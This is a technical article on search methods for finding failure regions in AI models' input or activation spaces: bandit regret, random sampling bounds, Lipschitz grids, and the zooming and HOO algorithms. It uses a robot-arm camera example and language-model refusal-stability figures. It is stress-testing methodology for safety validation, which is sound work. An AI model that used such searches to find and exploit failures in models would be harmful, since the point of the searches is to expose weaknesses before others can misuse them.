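# Search methods for locating failure regions in continuous input or activation spaces of AI models

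## The search problem, the spaces searched and the measures of success

AI models often work well under most conditions and badly under a few. A failure search looks for those few. A tester picks a condition, runs the model, scores its behavior, and uses the scores so far to pick the next condition. Engineers developed much of this practice, which they call safety validation, for aircraft, cars and other machines controlled by software. The theory of how to allocate a limited number of trials comes from statistics. Researchers now apply both to image classifiers, robot controllers and language models. Many of the conditions they vary are continuous, such as angle or brightness, so testers cannot try every value and must infer how the model behaves between the ones they test.

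Suppose a robot arm has to put a bowl on a plate. Its controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The developers trained the model with the camera in one fixed place, but customers may mount the camera up to twice as far away and swing it round the table by up to 75 degrees. The tester wants to know at which distances and angles the arm fails.

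*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved a simulated camera over about this range for ten such models, and also tilted it slightly. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% with the original camera to 4.3%. The model that performed best with the moved camera, π0-fast, still fell from 85.5% to 66.4%. Training on other views helps. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, 2026) used pairs of views of the same scene and reached 87.2% on the LIBERO-Plus camera tests. All these figures are averages over many camera positions, so they don't show where the failures lie, and failures are harder to find when there are fewer of them.

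### Test points, scores and failure regions

A test point is one camera setting, x = (r, θ), where r is the distance as a multiple of the original (1 to 2) and θ is the angle (0 to 75 degrees). A query is one run of the arm at x, and the query budget n is the number of runs the tester can afford. A judge turns each run into a number. In a simulator a few lines of code can do this, by checking whether the bowl reached the plate and returning 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The failure score f(x) is the average verdict over many runs at the same x, which in this case is the probability that the arm fails. Once the tester has chosen a threshold τ, say 0.5, the failure region is the set

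F = {x : f(x) ≥ τ}.

It may be one corner of the rectangle of settings, or several separate patches.

Fields differ in whether a low or a high score means failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a cost that falls as the system gets less safe, so a failure is any outcome with a cost below a threshold. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, score the gap between the output a human wanted and the output the model gave, so a higher score is worse. This difference matters less than whether the judge gives a graded score or only a yes or no. Corso and colleagues recommend a graded score, such as the closest distance between two aircraft, because near misses then guide the search towards collisions. For a robot arm placing a bowl on a plate, the judge could similarly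 measure how far from the plate the bowl landed.

Repeated runs at the same point can give different results, and this noise is large in language models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and had a judge label each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, where the model chooses each word partly at random, the label changed across five random seeds for 13 to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, which should remove this randomness, the label still changed for 5 to 12%. For one model, this was 81 requests, and at least 9 of those changes came from the judge alone.

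Noise matters most at the edge of the failure region. A yes-or-no verdict with mean f has variance f(1 − f), which is largest at f = 0.5, the threshold in the example. The tester needs 25 runs at a single camera setting there to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1, so a budget of 1,000 queries covers 40 settings.

The location of the failure region also depends on the judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate the same 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% of them safe, while Gemma-3-27B rated 13% safe. The percentages were much closer for requests about violence, self-harm and crime, where each judge rated fewer than 10% safe. Changing the judge can therefore move the failure region even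 when the tested model stays the same, and this risk is greatest where the harm is a matter of opinion.

Nearness needs a definition too. Multiples of distance and degrees of angle have no common unit, so the tester has to supply a metric, for example

d(x, x′) = |r − r′| + |θ − θ′|/75.

Under this metric, moving the camera from 1.2 to 1.3 times its original distance is the same size of step as swinging it 7.5 degrees, but the arm's behaviour may not change equally over the two steps. Any method that draws conclusions about a point from nearby tests depends on the choice of metric, which is much harder to make well in spaces less familiar than camera positions.

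### The spaces and who can search them

Two-dimensional spaces are relatively easy to search, but many problems need more dimensions. Fei and colleagues needed six numbers to describe the camera alone: its distance, two angles for its position around the scene, and three for the direction it points. The other spaces that testers search are inside neural networks and have far more dimensions. An embedding is a vector that represents a text or a token (a word or piece of a word). An activation is a vector of internal values that a model computes at one layer and one token position.

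| Space | One test point | Typical dimensions | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene parameters | A camera position, a light level | 2 to about 10 | Anyone with a simulator or the physical system |
| Generator latents | The vector from which an image generator makes one picture | 512 in StyleGAN; 16,384 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Anyone who can run the generator and show its pictures to the tested model |
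| Sentence embeddings | A text, located by its vector | 384 to several thousand | Anyone who can send text to the tested model and run an embedding model |
| Token embeddings | The vectors that enter a language model in place of words | 4,096 per token in Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone who holds the model's weights |
| Activations | The internal vector at one layer and position | 4,096 per layer and position in Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone who holds the model's weights |

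If a model's weights are published, as with Llama, Qwen and Gemma, anyone can search the spaces in the last two rows. For a closed model, only the developer and people it grants access can do so.

A tester who has a model's weights still has to search by trying points and looking at their scores, although access determines which coordinates the tester can set. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about, and they include very large neural networks even when the tester can read every weight.

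Some of these spaces also contain points that no user could produce. A customer might choose any camera setting in the rectangle, but large parts of a sentence-embedding space may correspond to no text at all. A tester cannot feed a sentence embedding to a chatbot, and has to write a text and compute its embedding. Sagar and colleagues, for example, edited summaries and recomputed a 1,024-number embedding after each edit. With token embeddings and activations, the tester can set the vector directly, and may find a failure at a point that no prompt produces.

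### Four goals

The least demanding goal is to find one failure of any kind, which Corso and colleagues call falsification. The search ends at the first x with f(x) ≥ τ, and the measure of success is how few queries it took. For the robot arm, one camera setting that causes a failure disproves the claim "works from any angle".

A more demanding goal is to find the worst failure, the x with the highest f. This makes sense only if scores are graded or runs are noisy, since otherwise all failures tie with a score of 1. Safety engineers often look for the most likely failure instead, which requires a probability model of the conditions. Such a model might be available for camera mounts but usually isn't for activations.

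Mapping the whole failure region is a larger task. It produces a boundary on the rectangle, which the maker could print in the manual, and the natural measure of error is the share of settings that the map puts on the wrong side. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) list mapping the region among their aims for a runway detector that they tested over two parameters.

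The fourth goal is to estimate how often failures occur:

P(failure) = the probability that f(x) ≥ τ when x comes from the distribution of conditions in use.

The measured rate depends on that distribution. Fei and colleagues kept their benchmark hard by dropping the tasks that all or most of their baseline models solved. Huang's 87.2% is a success rate on the remaining tasks, and the rate among real customers could be quite different. A search that concentrates on failures overcounts them, because it tests bad settings more often than customers would choose them. To correct for this, the tester has to weight each result by the probability of its setting in real use, divided by the probability that the search would pick it.

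A method that works well for one goal can work badly for another. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A search that finds the arm failing at (1.9, 70°) and keeps refining that spot may never visit a second patch near (1.1, 40°). Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure rate is safer, because the tester collects a sample of failures along the way and can take from it both an example and the most likely failure. This holds if the sample reaches every patch, but estimating the rate takes a lot of computation when the goal is only to find a first failure.

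### Cumulative and simple regret

Much of the theory concerns bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which an algorithm has K arms and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it pulls one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm's rewards come from its own fixed distribution, which the algorithm does not know, and the algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. In a failure search, an arm is a test point, a pull is a query, and the reward is the judge's verdict, so the "best" arm is the point where the model behaves worst. A continuous space has infinitely many arms, so the tester cannot pull every arm even once.

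Write f* for the highest expected score in the space, x₁, …, xₙ for the points tested, and x̂ for the single point that the tester returns at the end. Then

cumulative regret = n f* − (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)),

simple regret = f* − f(x̂).

Suppose the worst camera setting has f* = 0.9. One tester spends 80 queries on settings where f is 0.1 and 20 on the worst setting, then returns the worst setting. The cumulative regret is 80 × 0.8 = 64 and the simple regret is 0. Another tester finds a setting where f is 0.7 and runs it 100 times, for a cumulative regret of 20 and a simple regret of 0.2. The second tester does better on cumulative regret despite testing only one setting and missing the worst.

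Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two kinds of trial to explain the difference between cumulative regret, which counts losses during the search, and simple regret, which counts only the quality of the final choice. When doctors test treatments on severely ill patients, each inferior treatment harms someone, so losses during the trial count. When a cosmetics firm compares formulas for a cream, only the formula it finally sells matters. A tester with a simulator is in the same position as the firm, because a run at a safe camera setting uses one query and hurts nobody. Cumulative regret is even less suitable for tests on a physical robot arm, because the runs that lower it are the failures, which break the crockery.

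Keeping cumulative regret low can make simple regret shrink more slowly. For a finite number of arms, Bubeck and colleagues proved that if an algorithm always keeps its expected cumulative regret after n pulls within a constant multiple of ε(n), then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least of order e^(−Dε(n)), where D is a constant. Good bandit algorithms achieve ε(n) = ln n, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n, whereas spreading the pulls evenly over the arms makes it shrink exponentially. The slower rate arises because the best arm may return zeros on its first few pulls. An algorithm that avoids arms with poor results will then rarely pull that arm again, so it will rarely correct its low estimate.

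This result applies to large budgets. With small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues found that algorithms built for cumulative regret can return better points than even spreading does. A bound on cumulative regret is also useful to a tester, because returning one of the n tested points at random gives an expected simple regret equal to the expected cumulative regret divided by n. This conversion matters because most bandit research is about cumulative reward, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) observes. Both regrets measure progress towards high-scoring points, and a tester can reach zero simple regret without knowing anything about the shape of the failure region or the overall failure rate.

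### Random sampling and the 3/p rule

The plainest search draws every test point at random and ignores earlier results. Suppose that a share p of the space fails, and that a test inside this share always shows the failure. All of n independent draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

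because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If one simulated run of the arm takes 30 seconds, the costs are as follows.

| Share p that fails | 3/p | Exact number of tests | Time at 30 seconds a test |
|---|---|---|---|
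| 5% | 60 | 59 | half an hour |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 2.8 years |

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists several combinations of a language model and a task template that each had no failures in 100,000 evaluations when a majority vote of eight answers decided each evaluation. By the same arithmetic, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000.

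Random sampling can take many queries, but it is a strong baseline. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or assume smoothness. It also applies to ranks, so for any model, 59 random points have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst-scoring 5% of the space. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) uses quantiles for this reason when there are infinitely many arms. The worst 5% may still be harmless, and if scores are noisy, the tester needs more queries to find out which of the 59 points belong to it.

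The rule depends on how the tester draws the points. A share p of the space has a plain meaning for a rectangle of camera settings, but a share of activation space means little until the tester specifies a distribution, because a random vector of 4,096 numbers will hardly ever resemble anything a language model computes. The draws must also be independent. Kaur calculates that when prompts come in families of 25 close variants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 3,000 prompts count as only about 880 independent ones, or 29%.

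If noise makes the arm fail only half the time inside the bad region, the tester needs 6/p runs instead of 3/p. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good runs would produce about 30,000 false alarms in the three-million-run search, compared with an expected three real failures.

Kaur considers it an open question whether adaptive testing, in which each result guides the next choice, can avoid the 1/p growth for rare harms. It cannot if the scores of neighbouring settings are unrelated, because earlier results then give no information about untried settings, and no rule for choosing the next test beats random draws. The simplest assumption that relates the scores is a Lipschitz condition, which caps how much the score can change per unit of distance.

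## Covering a space with tests under a Lipschitz assumption

A failure score f satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for every two test points x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. (From here on, d without brackets is a number of dimensions.) Suppose L = 2 for the robot arm, under the metric that counts either a doubling of the camera's distance or a swing of 75 degrees as one unit. If the arm fails in 10% of runs at one setting, it fails in at most 30% at any setting 0.1 away. It cannot reach the threshold of 0.5 at any setting closer than 0.2, which is 15 degrees of swing if the camera's distance stays the same. One well-measured low score therefore clears a whole neighbourhood.

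The Lipschitz condition applies to the average verdict, and some tests can't meet it. If a simulator gives the same result every time and the judge answers only yes or no, then f is 0 or 1 everywhere and jumps at the edge of the failure region, which no finite L allows. The same problem arises when testing a program that simulates an environment. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) proves that if the program and environment are both Lipschitz, agreement at closely spaced test points limits how much the two can disagree elsewhere. A wall in the environment escapes this check "by not being Lipschitz at all". For the robot arm, a graded score may avoid the jump.

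### Covering numbers and covering dimension

The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain every point of the space. The camera settings can be drawn as a square with sides of length 1, with distance along one side and angle along the other. For now, we take the distance between two settings to be the larger of their two coordinate differences, so a ball of radius r is a square with sides of length 2r. Four balls of radius 1/4 cover the unit square, one in each quarter, with a test point at the center of each. With r = 1/8 it takes 16, and with r = 1/16 it takes 64. Halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by 4 in a square, by 8 in a cube and by 2^d in d dimensions.

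The covering dimension is the smallest d for which N(r), the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the space, satisfies N(r) ≤ c · r^(−d) at every radius r, for some constant c. It is 2 for the square and d for the d-dimensional cube. Potfer and Perchet (2026) note in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* that the cube needs at most (1/r)^d balls. The definition also works for spaces without coordinates, where d can be a fraction.

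The number of tests needed depends on the set that the tester searches, which may have a lower dimension than the space around it. If every customer mounts the camera on the same curved rail, the possible settings form a curve inside the square. The curve has covering dimension 1, although each setting has two coordinates. Similarly, the embeddings of real texts may have a lower covering dimension than their number of coordinates.

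### The regret of a grid

The simplest search that uses the Lipschitz condition tests only the points of a grid with spacing ε, of which there are about K = (1/ε)^d. It chooses among them with an ordinary bandit algorithm for K arms, such as UCB1. UCB1 always tests the point with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the point's average score so far plus a margin that shrinks the more that point is tested. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013) call this grid method UniformMesh and describe it as "extremely naïve" in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*.

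Its regret has two parts. Noise causes one of them. If n queries give each grid point about n/K tests, its average is uncertain by about √(K/n), and mistakes of this size on every query add up to about √(Kn). The grid itself causes the other part. The highest-scoring point in the space lies within about ε of some grid point, whose score can be lower by Lε. Even a tester who always picked the best grid point could therefore lose Lε per query, or Lεn in total. With L = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the sum is

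√(n/ε^d) + εn.

A finer grid makes the noise term larger and the grid term smaller. The two are equal when ε = n^(−1/(d+2)), and the cumulative regret is then of order

n^((d+1)/(d+2)).

With 10,000 queries in two dimensions, the best spacing is 0.1, which gives 100 grid points and makes the grid term and the noise term 1,000 each. A spacing of 0.5 gives 4 points, so the noise term falls to 200 but the grid term rises to 5,000. A spacing of 0.01 gives 10,000 points with one test each, and the noise term alone is 10,000, the maximum possible loss over 10,000 queries.

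Slivkins derives this result, including the logarithm, and extends it from cubes to any metric space with covering dimension d. For a general L, *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) obtains L^(d/(d+2)) · n^((d+1)/(d+2)). It removes the logarithm by replacing UCB1 with a better algorithm for finitely many arms.

### A hidden bump

No other method has a worst case of a lower order. To see why, suppose the failure score is ½ everywhere except on one small bump, where it rises to ½ + h. Under the Lipschitz condition, a rise of h needs a distance of at least h/L, so the bump's radius must be at least h/L. A bump of this radius could sit in about (L/h)^d places that don't overlap.

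Outside the bump, every yes-or-no test is a fair coin flip. Its result contains no hint of which way the bump lies, and is only weak evidence that the bump is somewhere else. On the bump the coin is biased by at most h, and it takes about 1/h² flips to tell such a coin from a fair one. Finding the bump therefore takes about

(L/h)^d × 1/h² = L^d / h^(d+2)

tests, and until then the tester loses h on almost every query. The hardest bump for a budget of n is one that takes about n tests to find. Its height is h = (L^d/n)^(1/(d+2)), and the total loss hn comes to L^(d/(d+2)) · n^((d+1)/(d+2)), the same order as the regret of the grid.

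Each result carries so little information that using earlier results to choose later tests barely helps. Slivkins proves by a reduction that choosing points carefully within each possible place doesn't help either. The centre of a place is its most informative point, and a tester can simulate a test elsewhere in that place by testing the centre and replacing some of the results with fair coin flips. A tester restricted to K centres can therefore do anything that a tester of the whole continuous space can do, so the known lower bound for K arms applies to both. *X-Armed Bandits* (2010) proves a similar bound for general metric spaces, in terms of how many well-separated points a space can hold.

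Ozaki and Liu (2026), in *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits*, proved a lower bound of this order for every method, including randomised methods with unlimited computation that know L and the noise level. They also analysed the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, a classical method for noise-free scores that always tests the point where the Lipschitz condition allows the highest score. In one dimension, its cumulative regret never exceeds 2L, however long it runs. In two or more dimensions, its regret can grow as √d · L · n^((d−1)/d), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

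A tester who cares only about simple regret faces the same difficulty, because they must find the bump to return a point on it. The same exponent appears in a problem that involves no maximisation. In *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study corrections to the internal state of a recurrent network, a model that carries a summary of its past from step to step. To check that a correction is safe, an auditor must confirm that states with different futures remain distinguishable by some margin. The number of test outcomes needed grows as the margin to the power −(k+2), where k counts only the directions that change the network's predictions and can be far smaller than the number of values in the state. Covering the space accounts for the k in the exponent, and averaging out noise accounts for the 2. Zhang and Xu prove a matching lower bound using a small local bump.

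### Tests needed as dimensions increase

With L, constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, dividing the regret by n gives an average regret of n^(−1/(d+2)) per test. Reducing this average to 0.1 takes 10^(d+2) tests.

| Space | d | Tests for an average regret of 0.1 | Time at 30 seconds a test | Increase in tests to halve the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera angle | 1 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 8 times |
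| Camera distance and angle | 2 | 10,000 | 3.5 days | 16 times |
| Full camera position and direction | 6 | 10⁸ | 95 years | 256 times |
| Ten scene parameters | 10 | 10¹² | 950,000 years | 4,096 times |
| Sentence embedding of 768 numbers | 768 | 10⁷⁷⁰ | about 10⁷⁶⁴ years | about 10²³² times |

Noise is a small part of the problem in high dimensions. Without it, the exponent falls from d + 2 to d, which divides the number of tests in every row by 100 but still leaves 10⁷⁶⁸ tests for the sentence embedding.

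These figures show how the number of tests grows, but they poorly predict how many a particular search would need. Multiplying the regret by a constant c multiplies the number of tests by c^(d+2), so setting constants to 1 can shift the larger entries by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Ozaki and Liu proved a lower bound with a constant of 1/16. With L = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, this constant is too small to rule out an average regret of 0.1 for any number of tests. For a target of 0.01, however, the bound requires at least 6.25^(d+2) tests in the worst case. That is about 1,500 tests for d = 2, 3.6 billion for d = 10 and 10⁶¹² for d = 768, so a worst-case guarantee over all 768 dimensions is infeasible with either constant.

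Random sampling seemed to need far fewer tests, since 59 draws have a 95% chance of including a point from the worst-scoring 5% of any space. The two results are compatible because a failure can occupy far less than 5% of the space. In ten dimensions, a bump of radius 0.1 fills about one ten-millionth of the cube, if distance is measured as the largest coordinate difference. The grid's guarantee covers a failure this small, but 59 random draws will almost certainly miss it.

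### The choice of metric

*Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2007) introduced the general form of the problem, in which the algorithm is given the metric at the start and only the scores are unknown. The theorem assumes that the scores are Lipschitz under that metric, so a different metric changes the guarantee even though the model stays the same.

Suppose the arm's failure probability can climb from 0 to 1 within a swing of 15 degrees, but changes by at most 0.1 when the camera's distance changes by a tenth of its original value. If 75 degrees count as one unit, then 15 degrees are a distance of 0.2 and L = 5. To keep the grid error Lε at 0.1, the tester needs a spacing of 0.02 along both axes, or 50 × 50 = 2,500 grid points. If 15 degrees count as one unit instead, L falls to 1 and the spacing can be 0.1. The angle axis is now five units long and still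 needs 50 points, but the camera axis needs only 10, so the grid has 500 points with the same error. With ten parameters, of which one is steep, the same rescaling shrinks the grid by a factor of 5⁹, or about two million. Multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the number of grid points, because L falls as the space grows.

This saving depends on knowing which axis is steep. If a tester stretches the camera's distance by mistake and still assumes L = 1, the grid also has 500 points, but neighbouring angles are 7.5 degrees apart and the failure probability can change by 0.5 between them. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the tester cannot detect the error from the calculation.

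Changing the form of the distance can also change the dimension. If the distance between two camera angles is the square root of their difference, a ball of radius r covers an interval of length 2r², so the number of balls grows as r^(−2) and the single angle has covering dimension 2. The number of tests needed, by the formula in the table, rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but the tester assumes less. The condition is now a Hölder condition with exponent ½, under which the score may rise infinitely steeply at a point, as √x does at zero.

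Two extreme examples show how much the number of tests depends on the metric. If every two different points are at distance 1, any score between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with L = 1. But a ball with a radius below 1 then contains only its centre, so no finite number of tests covers an infinite space. If instead the distance between two points is the difference between their failure scores, the condition always holds and the covering dimension is at most 1, even for sentence embeddings. About 1,000 tests would then be enough, but nobody can compute this distance without already knowing the scores. The dimension of 768 in the table comes from treating every coordinate of the embedding as equally important. A metric that ignored harmless differences in wording could give a much lower dimension, provided that the failure score did not depend on them either.

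L is also set by the steepest change anywhere in the space. Slivkins points out that a few outliers can force the distances to be very large, which makes them less informative everywhere else. The grid argument, however, needs the Lipschitz condition only between the highest-scoring point and its nearest grid point. Steep changes elsewhere don't affect it, but the tester doesn't know in advance where that highest-scoring point is.

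L can be estimated from the tests themselves, but this takes many tests in high dimensions. Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu divide the space into equal cubes, test random points in each, and estimate L from the largest difference between the averages of neighbouring cubes. They then use this estimate to choose the grid spacing. If the slope of f doesn't change too abruptly, long enough runs achieve the same order of regret as if L were known. The method needs at least three cubes along each axis, which makes 9 cubes for two camera parameters, 59,049 for ten parameters and about 10³⁶⁶ for a 768-number embedding.

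Even with a good metric, a uniform grid samples safe regions as densely as dangerous ones. This is unavoidable only when the function has a hidden bump, and Kleinberg and colleagues consider the functions used to prove such lower bounds contrived. When few points score close to the maximum, an algorithm that refines its grid as results come in can replace d in the regret bound with the smaller zooming dimension, which depends only on how many balls are needed to cover those points.

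## Algorithms that divide the space as they learn

The zooming algorithm and hierarchical optimistic optimisation (HOO) start with a coarse division of the space and refine it where they find high scores. Like UCB1, both use optimistic estimates to choose the next test, but their estimates also account for untested points.

### The zooming algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues designed the zooming algorithm to keep a list of active points and test only those. It runs in phases of 2, 4, 8 and so on queries, and each phase starts with an empty list and ignores earlier results. In phase i, an active point x with m tests so far has the confidence radius

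r(x) = √(8i / (2 + m)).

With high probability, the average verdict at x is within r(x) of the true score f(x). The algorithm also draws a ball of radius r(x) around x and treats every point in it as covered. If the metric is scaled so that L = 1, scores inside the ball differ from f(x) by at most r(x), which is no more than the uncertainty about f(x) itself. Each query then takes two steps:

1. If some point of the space lies outside every ball, make it active.
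2. Test the active point with the highest index, which is its average verdict plus 2r(x).

Each test shrinks the ball around the tested point. When the ball no longer covers some nearby points, one of them becomes active. High-scoring points receive the most tests, so active points are dense around them and sparse elsewhere.

The index includes 2r(x) to allow for both noise and distance. Some ball always contains the worst setting, whose score is f*. The centre of that ball scores at least f* − r, and its average verdict is at most r below its score, so its index is at least f*. The algorithm tests the point with the highest index, so that point's index is also at least f*. Its average verdict is at most r above its score, so its score is at least f* − 3r. A point whose score is Δ below f* therefore gets no more tests once its radius is less than Δ/3, which takes on the order of log(n)/Δ²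 tests.

The constants in this proof make the algorithm slow to start. Suppose the tester varies only the camera angle, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the first active point is in the middle. In the phase of 1,024 queries, that point's ball covers the whole range until its radius falls to 0.5, so the algorithm tests that one angle 318 times, almost a third of the phase. A smaller constant would speed this up, but the proof would no longer apply. Ozaki and Liu avoid the repetition with LiP-UCB, which uses the Lipschitz condition to share information between neighbouring points, so a test at 40 degrees also narrows the estimate at 41. Its expected regret matches the worst-case lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, but like the zooming algorithm it needs to know L.

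### Hierarchical optimistic optimisation

Finding a point outside every ball can itself require a search of the whole space. HOO, the algorithm of *X-Armed Bandits*, avoids this by fixing in advance how the space will split. The whole space is one cell, which splits into two halves, each of which splits again, and so on. These cells form a tree, and HOO stores only the part that it has visited. For a cell at depth h that contains T of the n tests so far, it computes

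U = average verdict in the cell + √(2 ln n / T) + νρ^h.

The square root allows for noise and shrinks as the cell receives more tests. The last term allows for differences in score within the cell. The tester chooses ν and ρ so that νρ^h is at least as large as the largest possible difference within a cell at depth h. On an interval of length 1 with L = 1, setting ν = 1 and ρ = ½ makes this term equal to the cell's width. A cell without tests has an infinite bound.

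The highest score in a cell must lie in one of its halves, so the larger of the two halves' bounds is also a bound on the cell. HOO keeps whichever bound is lower:

B = min(U, the larger B of the two halves).

If a cell has U = 0.8 and its halves have B values of 0.6 and 0.5, the cell's B is 0.6. HOO computes B from the smallest cells upwards. To choose the next test, it starts from the whole space and repeatedly moves into the half with the higher B until it reaches an untested cell.

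The table shows five queries over camera angles from 0 to 75 degrees, with made-up verdicts. HOO tests the centre of each cell and chooses at random between two untested halves.

| Query | Cell | Angle tested | Verdict | B for 0–37.5° afterwards | B for 37.5–75° afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–37.5° | 19° | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |
| 2 | 37.5–75° | 56° | 1 | 1.68 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 56–75° | 66° | 1 | 1.98 | 2.55 |
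| 4 | 37.5–56° | 47° | 0 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 19–37.5° | 28° | 0 | 1.77 | 2.20 |

The two failures at wide angles lead the algorithm to place queries 3 and 4 in the upper half of the range. Query 4 finds no failure, which lowers the average there to 2/3. The lower half has been tested only once, so its bound is now slightly higher than the upper half's, and query 5 goes there. The arm succeeds again, so query 6 returns to the upper half and tests one half of the cell from 56 to 75 degrees. All the bounds after the first query are above 1, the highest possible score, so at this stage they only rank the cells.

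HOO updates every stored cell after each query, so its total computing time for n queries grows as n². *X-Armed Bandits* also describes a version that limits the depth of the tree when the query budget is known in advance. This version takes time of order n log n and has nearly the same regret bound.

### Zooming dimension and near-optimality dimension

The regret of both algorithms depends on how much of the space scores almost as high as the worst setting. The zooming dimension is the smallest z for which, at every r, at most C · r^(−z) sets of diameter r/8 can cover the band of points

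{x : r/2 < f* − f(x) ≤ r},

where C is a constant. Active points in this band are too far apart for two of them to share a set, so there are at most about r^(−z) of them. Each receives about 1/r² tests, and each test loses about r, so the band costs r^(−(z+1)) in total. Adding up the bands, and balancing them against the small loss from points even closer to f*, gives a cumulative regret of order

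n^((z+1)/(z+2)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the formula for the grid with z in place of d, and the algorithm doesn't need to know z.

Suppose the failure score falls in proportion to the distance from the worst setting. The points whose scores are within r of f* then form a ball of radius r. Covering this ball takes the same number of sets of diameter r/8 however small r is, so z = 0 and regret grows as √n.

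At a quadratic peak, the score falls with the square of the distance, so the points scoring within r of f* form a ball of radius √r. Covering this ball takes about (√r/r)^d = r^(−d/2) sets of size r, so z = d/2. With two camera parameters and r = 0.01, the ball has a radius of 0.1 and needs about 100 sets. Kleinberg and colleagues obtain d/2 for any smooth function with a single maximum that curves downwards in every direction, so this case may be more common than the sharp peak.

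With all constants set to 1, the numbers of tests for an average regret of 0.1 are as follows.

| Scene parameters | Grid | Quadratic peak | Sharp peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 10⁸ | 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁷ | 100 |

The last column is too optimistic, because the algorithm must find the peak before it can refine around it, and the number of queries this takes grows exponentially with d. That growth is hidden in the constants. *X-Armed Bandits* works them out for a quadratic peak when the tester has matched the measure of distance to the peak's shape, which brings the rate down to √n. In two dimensions, the bound is about 6,500 · √(n ln n), which is below n, the most that any search could lose, only when n exceeds about 880 million. HOO may do far better than its bound, but a tester can't work out how many queries to plan for from the rate alone.

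HOO's own measure is the near-optimality dimension. Let N(ε) be the number of disjoint balls of radius ε that fit into the set {x : f(x) ≥ f* − cε}, where c is a constant. The near-optimality dimension is the rate at which N(ε) grows as ε shrinks. If the score falls in proportion to r^a, where r is the distance from the maximum and a ≥ 1, this dimension is (1 − 1/a)d. It is 0 for a sharp peak (a = 1) and d/2 for a quadratic one (a = 2), the same as the zooming dimension.

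### Flat-topped failure regions

A failure region may have no peak. For example, the robot arm might fail on every run within a patch of camera settings, so that f = 1 throughout. Suppose the patch is a disc in the square of settings and the score falls at a constant slope outside it. The points that score between r/2 and r below the maximum then form a thin ring around the disc. About 1/r sets cover this ring, so the zooming dimension is 1, or d − 1 for the same shape in d dimensions. The set in HOO's definition also includes the disc, which has room for about 1/ε² balls, so the near-optimality dimension is 2, the same as for the whole square.

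*X-Armed Bandits* describes the two dimensions as equal in metric spaces, but the disc is a counterexample. The regret bounds differ too, at n^(2/3) for the zooming algorithm and n^(3/4) for HOO. The lower figure describes the problem better, because tests inside the disc add nothing to cumulative regret. Potfer and Perchet go further and show that a large flat top makes the problem easier. If the set of maximisers has dimension d*, their algorithm has regret of order

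n^((z+1)/(max(z, d*)+2)).

For the disc, z = 1 and d* = 2, so this is √n. The gain shrinks in higher dimensions. For a ten-dimensional ball, the exponent is 0.83, compared with 0.91 from the zooming dimension alone.

Inside the disc, every active point has the same score, so the index is highest for those with the fewest tests. The zooming algorithm therefore spreads its queries over the whole disc. This produces many examples of failure but few tests near the edge, where they are needed to map the region.

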